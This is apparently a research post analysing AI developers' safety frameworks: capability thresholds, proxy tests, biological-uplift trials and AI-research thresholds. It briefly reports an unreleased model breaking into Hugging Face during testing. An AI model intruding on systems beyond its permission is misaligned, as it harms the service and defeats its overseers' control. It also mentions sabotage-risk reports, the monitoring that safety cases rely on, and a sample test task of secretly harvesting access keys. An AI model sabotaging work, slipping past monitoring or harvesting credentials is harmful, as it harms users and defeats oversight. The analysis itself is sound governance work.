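Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may reach a threshold in one area long before it reaches one in another, so it does not move up a level all at once. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider the full list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

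The next major change was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite published in February. Anthropic had found that listing controls for future levels of capability was "overly rigid". The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold and the attackers it must cover. At the threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, for instance, a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses the term "ASL-3" for protections it already has in place.

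The four updates since then have kept this structure. Version 3.4 has separate thresholds for two kinds of help with weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. It also revised the automated research threshold, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Proxy tests and a safety margin

Rule-out, the judgement that a model has not reached a threshold, has to rely on indirect evidence. The 2023 version of the policy used proxy tests, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, and left a margin between the level of ability that triggered an alarm and the level that worried Anthropic.

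Anthropic listed five sample tasks for testing whether a model could survive independently. In one, the model had to add an administrator's page to a piece of web software. In another, it had to set up an imitation of Anthropic's service to secretly collect customers' access keys. Anthropic meant each task to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. A model that passed at least half the tasks reached the warning threshold.

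A test like this can miss a model by chance. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing a given task in ten tries. With five such tasks, it has to pass three, which it would do about 77% of the time. The test would therefore miss nearly a quarter of models with exactly the success rate Anthropic was worried about. Adding tasks would reduce that share.

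The size of the margin depended on how often Anthropic ran the tests. The company measured progress in effective compute, roughly the compute a model would have needed to reach its performance without better training methods. It planned to run tests at every fourfold increase, as well as every three months, and aimed for a sixfold margin.

The margin has to be larger than the gap between tests. Suppose that a model is tested each time its effective compute grows fourfold, and that it becomes dangerous at 600 units. With a sixfold margin, the alarm goes off at 100. A model that narrowly passes at 99 is next tested at 396, where it sets off the alarm. Its compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it became dangerous, which gives the testers time to finish. With a threefold margin, the alarm would go off at 200, and a model that narrowly passed at 199 would not be tested again until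 796, after it had become dangerous.

### The written case

The 2024 version replaced the fixed tests with a written case that a model was far enough below a threshold. The case had four parts:

- Staff had to identify the most likely ways that someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and explain why they had not missed an important one.
- They had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a failure was not the fault of the test.
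- They had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results, even from a version of the model without its safety training.
- They had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

If staff could not make the case that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic would act as if the model had reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this basis, without having concluded that the model had reached the weapons threshold.

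### Where rule-out relies on order

A proxy test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the ability builds on what the test measures, so that no model can fail the test and still have the ability. The 2023 policy applied this logic by letting testers begin with a simple multiple-choice test and skip the more thorough ones unless the model did well. A model that did badly on the questions but could still guide someone through the dangerous work would not have been tested further.

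Anthropic used the same logic for AI research in 2024 and 2025. Its earlier checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Anthropic would conclude that a model without this ability had not reached either research threshold.

The inference is quite strong for the first threshold, because programming is part of a researcher's job. A model that can't do the programming can't fully automate the job, whatever order its abilities developed in. The inference is weaker for the second threshold, the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. A model could suggest excellent experiments or make one expensive step much cheaper while failing at many ordinary software tasks, which people would do instead. Such a model might be unlikely, but failing the checkpoint doesn't rule it out.

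Anthropic eventually found the research threshold hard to rule out even with direct evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

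The current policy allows for this shift. A developer's case that its AI won't carry out catastrophic sabotage may at first depend heavily on what the AI can't do. As that becomes harder to show, the case must also include evidence about how the AI tends to behave, how closely people monitor it and what its access to other systems lets it do. Uneven abilities then matter less, because the developer no longer has to infer from one skill that the AI lacks another, but the monitoring has to be reliable.

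### Why the fixed margins went

The sixfold margin also depends on steady progress. In the example, the alarm is useful because the model's abilities grow gradually between 99 and 396 units. If a dangerous ability appeared suddenly at 150 units, the true danger level would be 150 instead of 600, and the margin between the alarm and the danger would shrink from sixfold to 1.5-fold. The model would already have the ability by the next test.

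Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict margins with its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions in future. The new policy replaced the margin with the informal forecasts in the written case.

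Anthropic kept the fourfold increase in effective compute as a reason for a new round of full tests, but lengthened the other interval from three months to six. Staff working to the three-month deadline had been spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. (One round was three days late, which Anthropic reported as a failure to follow its policy.)

An interval measured in months becomes less protective when progress speeds up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At twice the speed, six months brings as much progress as a year did before. An interval measured in effective compute would adjust automatically, because the next fourfold increase would come sooner.

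Neither kind of interval protects against a sudden jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists possible sudden changes in relevant abilities with scale as one limitation of its case on misaligned AI. The current policy sets no numerical margin. It requires a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

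### Google DeepMind's separate levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, set a separate series of levels for each risk area from the start. These Critical Capability Levels are points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without additional protections. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment.

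The numbering starts again in each area, so level 1 in cyberattacks has no particular relationship to level 1 in AI research. The safeguards also differ by area. In the February 2025 version, DeepMind recommended security level 2, on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, for a model that reached its weapons level, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Under Anthropic's original scheme, both models might have had the same level, "ASL-3" or "ASL-4", and therefore the same protections.

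With separate levels for each area, a model can be rated advanced in one and weak in another, but testers still have to rule out each level within its area. The first version of DeepMind's framework therefore had a margin much like Anthropic's. DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with early-warning tests that would go off before a model reached a critical level. Like Anthropic's margin, this one depends on steady progress.

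### The case for a few coarse levels

An advantage of coarse levels is that outsiders can understand them. An employee or journalist who knows that a model is at ASL-3 can look up which safeguards it should have and ask whether they are in place. A separate argument for each danger takes much longer to check, and experts may disagree about whether it is sound. With its first policy, Anthropic aimed to establish "clear expectations and accountability". In the current version, it concedes that flexibility creates a problem, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

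Clear rules are also easier for governments to copy. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that such policies make effective regulation easier by showing what companies already do and giving them a way to improve. This applies to any safety framework, with or without coarse levels, but a legislator would probably find a short list of levels easier to adapt than a set of arguments.

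The history of Anthropic's levels gives weaker support to the idea that they were enforceable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund note that the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. The promise to pause also had exceptions. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed it to do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

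The levels also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached one, which Williams and Freund report as one of the company's justifications for the rewrite. A higher level could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so staff who declared that a model had reached it would be imposing a large burden on their employer. Coarse levels make this worse by attaching many requirements to a single judgement. Smaller steps would reduce the burden of each admission, and Anthropic now suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

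Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. Anthropic's main justification was that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful competitors and lose its ability to do safety research.

### What the rewrite gained and lost

Williams and Freund consider the promise to pause the biggest loss. They think dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have attracted far more attention than publishing a report that admits to a high risk. Anthropic also moved protection against theft by governments from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Its default before the rewrite was strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them, but the default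 is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

In return, the company must publish regular risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the changes but became more positive, since they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. They still worry that other developers will weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

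Others put more weight on the broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had explicitly told them to hold the company to its policy.

These losses are an argument for firm commitments, but not necessarily for whole-model levels. Anthropic gave up whole-model levels in October 2024 but, until February 2026, kept its promise to pause. During those 16 months it had separate thresholds for different dangers and specified safeguards in advance for at least the nearest ones. A developer can recognise that a model's capabilities are uneven and still make promises that outsiders can check.

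Who decides whether a model has reached a threshold may matter more than the number of levels. Anthropic chose METR to review the automated research section of its August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that AI at Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

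Readers can't fully check either judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so outsiders learned more than they would have if the company had simply announced a level.

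## The biological weapons threshold

Anthropic's thresholds for particular dangers still refer to people. For biological weapons, the lower threshold covers a model that could help someone with a basic technical background, and the upper one covers a model that could replace a leading specialist. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the lower threshold covers a model that could help novices. The novice is the person using the model, so this wording assumes little about the model itself. Human patterns of ability matter more in testing, because developers often have to treat expert-level scores on written questions as a sign that a model can give practical help.

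### The wording of the thresholds

The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). All four also cover chemical weapons.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model makes possible | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and using it | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
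| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat | Strengthen security, and add safeguards against misuse before release |
| Anthropic, upper (CB-2) | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Developing and using a novel weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses |
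| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

The two lower thresholds differ slightly. A model reaches Anthropic's if it can "significantly help" such people, and OpenAI's if its help enables novices to create the threat. Neither company gives a number. At the upper thresholds, OpenAI would stop development, while Anthropic would widen the protections it already has. Anthropic also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry at that point, but as Williams and Freund note, it doesn't commit unconditionally to its industry-wide recommendations.

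OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's upper threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline keeps the comparison from shifting as models improve. Suppose 5% of novices could complete some task with the 2021 tools, 15% with last year's model and 20% with this year's. Success is four times as likely with this year's model as with the 2021 tools, but only a third more likely than with last year's model. A developer that compared each new model only with the previous one could release a long series of models without any of them appearing to add much.

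The threshold describes the model's user, which largely answers the objection that thresholds treat models like developing humans. Testers have to determine what a novice can do with the model, not whether the model itself is at a novice's or an expert's stage.

Anthropic's upper threshold is harder to defend in this way. Before 26 May 2026 it concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It now concerns whether a model can "functionally substitute" for expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities but would otherwise need to recruit one of those specialists. Anthropic calls the revision a clarification, but the human comparison now applies to the model itself rather than the people using it. The word "functionally"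 limits that comparison to the specialist's job, so the model doesn't need the specialist's other abilities.

### From written questions to the laboratory

The closer a proxy test for these thresholds is to laboratory work, the slower and more expensive it is, and the less often developers run it.

| Test | Who does the task | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model alone | Recall of facts about biology | Whether anyone could put the facts to use |
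| Troubleshooting questions | The model alone | Practical knowledge of why experiments fail | Manual skill, and a novice's ability to ask the right question |
| Written plans | People with and without the model | The quality of a plan on paper | Whether the plan would work |
| Laboratory trials | People with and without the model | Success at real laboratory tasks | Getting the materials and equipment, and combining the tasks |

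WMDP, the multiple-choice test on which the best models outscore experts, is of limited use here. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares many of the test's questions to a science quiz. In another common test, models have to find errors that the test makers inserted into published laboratory instructions, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

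The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is closer to practical work. Its questions are about solving problems that come up in virology laboratories, and SecureBio intended the answers to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access.

The question format may account for much of this low score. The version SecureBio gave the experts required them to select every correct statement. Someone who judges each of a question's five statements correctly 75% of the time will get the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). The experts may therefore have known a good deal more than 22.1% suggests, and a model that scores twice as high doesn't necessarily know twice as much.

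Claude went from below the experts' score to comfortably above it within a year, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Some developers give their models only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) excludes the 172 of 279 questions that need images, and warns that its results don't apply to the complete test. Since the models in BabyVision and Humanity's First Exam made many of their mistakes on pictures, a text-only score could make a model seem more useful in a laboratory than it is.

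Epoch AI considers a poor score on such tests a good sign that a model adds little risk, and a high score ambiguous. Treating a poor score as reassuring assumes that models learn to answer these questions before they can give dangerous help. Anthropic's early use of multiple-choice questions to screen models relied on the same assumption. But a model that fails an expert's questions might still help a novice find suitable instructions and get started.

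Anthropic has also run trials, for Claude Opus 4 and other models, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A similarly designed experiment by other researchers in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic's groups had only 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). It lists no human uplift trial for any of the other six developers it covers.

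Epoch AI found the results of the planning trial hard to interpret. The internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be five times that, or 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high as the internet-only group. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme or the range of possible scores.

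In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. It found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic suggested that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words, may be less of an obstacle than many had thought, though eight people are far too few to settle the question.

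### The trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI tools (76 people) or the internet with AI models (77 people). Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

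Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks representing parts of the work needed to produce a virus, using a safe stand-in for a dangerous virus. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

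The participants closely matched the people described in the lower thresholds. Most were undergraduates, and about four in five were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. By December 2026, most of them were well over a year old.

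| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people with high attendance | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 0.025 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. By that standard, AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. It did seem to help people grow cells, especially those who attended nearly all the sessions.

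The main result is weak evidence either way, because only nine people completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the real rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

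The researchers combined all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest advantage, mostly in starting tasks and getting further through them.

### Why high scores didn't produce more successes

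Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their results on written tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. In the laboratory, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

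A person who could outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions could probably also choose the right materials for a simplified task, but these abilities seem to be separate here. The researchers suggest that the novices lacked the background to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, which may have been part of the problem. Experts wrote the questions in the written tests in technical language, so those tests don't measure how well a model responds to a confused beginner.

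The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded an image, although the work includes judging the health of cells by eye. But people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing a technique was more useful than reading about it.

The experts' expectations of the novices were also wrong. They expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than the researchers had expected. So few people could accurately measure small amounts of liquid, which was the entry requirement, that the researchers had to relax it on the second day. If experts can misjudge which tasks are difficult for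 human beginners, a threshold that refers to novices needs evidence about novices as well as about models.

The trial left out several obstacles that an attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, the researchers simplified some tasks, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. In other respects the trial may have understated the risk, because a real attacker may have more time and determination. Epoch AI had warned of this problem with such studies before the results came out. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

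Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments overestimate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skills alone, but it doesn't show how often people succeed or whether the same is true in biology. The internet-only group provides more direct evidence, because a few of its members (5 of 76) completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher or an AI model.

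No comparable public trial appears to have tested the models of 2026. These models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, so the 1.4-fold estimate could be much too low for them.

### The safeguards decision of May 2025

Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4 before the trial began. It had results from about ten kinds of test, including the planning trials, virology questions and attempts by experts to get dangerous help. According to Anthropic's report on the safeguards, the model was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of these proxy tests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 was also better at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

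Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. It did so because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although it had been able to rule them out for every earlier model. According to the announcement, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, Anthropic could still rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day.

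Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the new safeguards. Separate AI models, called classifiers, monitored what users asked and what Claude answered, and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related help. The main drawback for users was that the classifiers might occasionally block harmless questions. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Anthropic wanted to test and improve the safeguards before it definitely needed them, and said it might remove them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

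Epoch AI thought the tests provided no strong evidence that Opus 4 could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but agreed that nobody could rule it out. It considered Anthropic's decision largely justified. The laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because its result doesn't rule out a 2.6-fold increase in success.

### The lower threshold in 2026

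By the second half of 2026, Anthropic routinely applied the lower threshold's safeguards to its stronger models. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the threshold, and in September it did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's system card (a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model). It also did so for Claude Sonnet 5.5, although it had been able to rule the threshold out for Sonnet 4 in 2025. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic went further and judged that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

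Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Opus 5 matched Anthropic's strongest models on many tasks but was weaker on biological threats, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. This is some evidence that developers can limit a dangerous skill while improving a model's general abilities, though in this case not by enough to keep the model below the lower threshold.

Because the danger depends on who is using the model, Anthropic can also vary the safeguards by user. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

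The people who misuse a model may not be novices. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic's report is a selection of notable cases, so it can't show what share of would-be attackers are scientists.

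A scientist working alone doesn't fit either of Anthropic's thresholds very well, because they have far more than a basic technical background but lack the resources of a large team. The ordinary safeguards still apply to them, but their uplift is hard to measure. A trial with novices may greatly underestimate how much a model helps someone who can recognise its mistakes.

### Ruling out the upper threshold

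Anthropic has found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models have reached the upper threshold. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't done so, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the system card containing this judgment, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic says that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

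A threshold for significant help to well-resourced teams would be hard to reconcile with that admission. Under the revised wording, adopted a few weeks earlier, a model can give such help and still be below the threshold, provided it can't replace the specialist. The revision may reflect the danger better if scarce specialists are the main obstacle, but a model must also be more capable before the next safeguards apply.

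Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic based its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 mostly on the model's failure to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice.

Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.2 gives an idea of this evidence. Participants, some of them in expert teams, used the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, involving either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

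- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.
- In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have completed the task in the time without the model.
- No report, for this model or any earlier one, scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.
- The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

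A human researcher who could do three weeks of analysis in two days would usually know which results were worth pursuing. Mythos 5.2 is more uneven, and Anthropic is right not to infer good judgement from fast analysis. The low feasibility scores are also fairly reassuring because the participants could add their own judgement, and even the best report, from an expert team, wasn't very feasible.

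Testers risk looking for a specialist's way of working when the threshold concerns only the specialist's results. A model with mediocre judgement might succeed by producing and checking a very large number of designs, as early chess programs did with brute search. This is harder in biology than in chess because checking a design may take weeks in a laboratory, so judgement about which designs to try remains valuable. Better simulations or automated laboratories would make that judgement less important.

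### Whether the tests would reveal a sudden step

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the upper threshold, but complains that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then makes a loose overall judgement without stating what result would have changed it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' current failings, and doubts that these tests would reveal this in advance.

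Uneven abilities make a sudden step more plausible. Suppose a project needs five abilities, and a model has a 90% chance of success at four of them but only 5% at the fifth. Its chance of completing the project is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3%. If a new training method or an outside tool raises the fifth to 90%, the chance of success rises to 59%, with no change in the other four. A tester who had watched only the overall result would have seen very little before the jump. (The example assumes that success at each ability is independent.)

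*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that the current design makes this worse. When a threshold describes only the end point, any missing ability is a reason to decide that a model hasn't reached it, even if the model has all the others. The essay proposes intermediate levels, with results that developers specify in advance. Partial evidence would then be a reason to strengthen safeguards, and a developer who didn't would have to explain why.

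Intermediate levels resemble developmental milestones, and could fail in the same way if they required abilities to appear in a fixed order. In the example, a warning that depended on the fifth ability would come too late, but one triggered when a model had any four of the five would come before the jump, whichever ability came last.

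## AI research thresholds stated as career stages

Companies often define thresholds for automated AI research by the career stage of the people a model could replace, such as an entry-level researcher or a mid-career engineer, whereas biological thresholds mostly describe the person using the model. The concern is that a model able to do AI research would help build better models, which would then do more of the research. New abilities, including dangerous ones in biology or hacking, could arrive faster than developers could test for them.

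Career stages roughly rank human researchers by ability, since someone who can lead a research project can nearly always do a junior colleague's work. As a measure of how far automation has gone, they would be misleading if a model could take over parts of a senior researcher's job while it was still unreliable at parts of a junior one's.

### The thresholds of 2025

By May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a lower and an upper threshold for AI research:

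| Threshold | Ability | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely | Security against criminals and other non-state attackers, and a written case about misaligned goals |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Fit two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to early 2024, into one year | At least security against state attackers |
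| OpenAI, High | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | OpenAI's High security standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's lower threshold required a model to be able to do all of an entry-level researcher's work. A model that could do only 95% of it would fall short, even if it excelled at things no junior researcher could do. OpenAI's High threshold is based on a model's effect on researchers' work, compared with what they could do in 2024, so a model's strengths can make up for its weaknesses.

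OpenAI calls the High level a "milestone" and treats it as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. The company wants to have made significant progress on safety research and security by then, so that both are ready for the Critical level. Doctors similarly use a child's milestones to judge what is likely to come next. The High level gives useful warning only if the Critical level comes well after it.

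Anthropic put a number on its upper threshold. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, from three sources:

4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after the main training) ≈ 35.

Two years of such growth in one year would be 35² = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. This upper threshold looked more precise than a job title, but it depended heavily on the factor of 3, which was an informal estimate. A factor of 2 would have put the threshold at about 550, and a factor of 4 at about 2,200.

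### OpenAI's framework since April 2025

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons for the rewrite. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and OpenAI had found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

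OpenAI kept using the old framework in the meantime. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, the first time the company had placed any model at that level. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework for this. Neither post changes the research thresholds.

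Astra offers some evidence of what would happen if a model reached the Critical threshold for research, since the 2025 framework prescribes a halt in both areas. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, according to OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Other models took up about 85% of that capacity, so the total number of chips in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed barely changed.

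Halting a model's development because of its research ability could have the same weakness. Researchers who had to stop developing one model could use its chips to develop others, with help from a model just below the threshold. OpenAI recognises the general problem and suggests that any discussion of the pace of AI should cover how companies use the computing power that new restrictions free up.

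### From one junior job to the whole staff

In February 2026, ruling out the entry-level threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required more subjective judgement than Anthropic wanted. By April, the company had dropped the entry-level job from its thresholds. A threshold based on a whole job is likely to require subjective judgement. Once a model passes most short programming tasks, the remaining doubts are about abilities such as running a project for several weeks or noticing that a result is wrong, and someone has to judge how much of the job depends on them.

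A model reaches Anthropic's current threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

- It could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing some of the research.

Anthropic chose to test AI research before fields such as energy or robotics partly because AI research probably suits the strengths of current AI systems. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report it publishes with significant redactions. It also recommends that developers with such models protect against their own insiders, including the chief executive.

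The first condition is stricter than the old entry-level one, because it covers every research job from the most junior to the most senior. A model that lacks even one indispensable skill would not qualify. The cost limit excludes a model that could do the work only at an absurd price. If a researcher costs $1,500 a day, for example, a model that does the same work for up to $7,500 would count.

The second condition can apply while people still do much of the work. It requires AI capabilities to advance at double the usual rate, with two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means roughly an 81-fold increase in one year.

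The meaning of "usual" has changed since April, when Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. Since July, progress must also be double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

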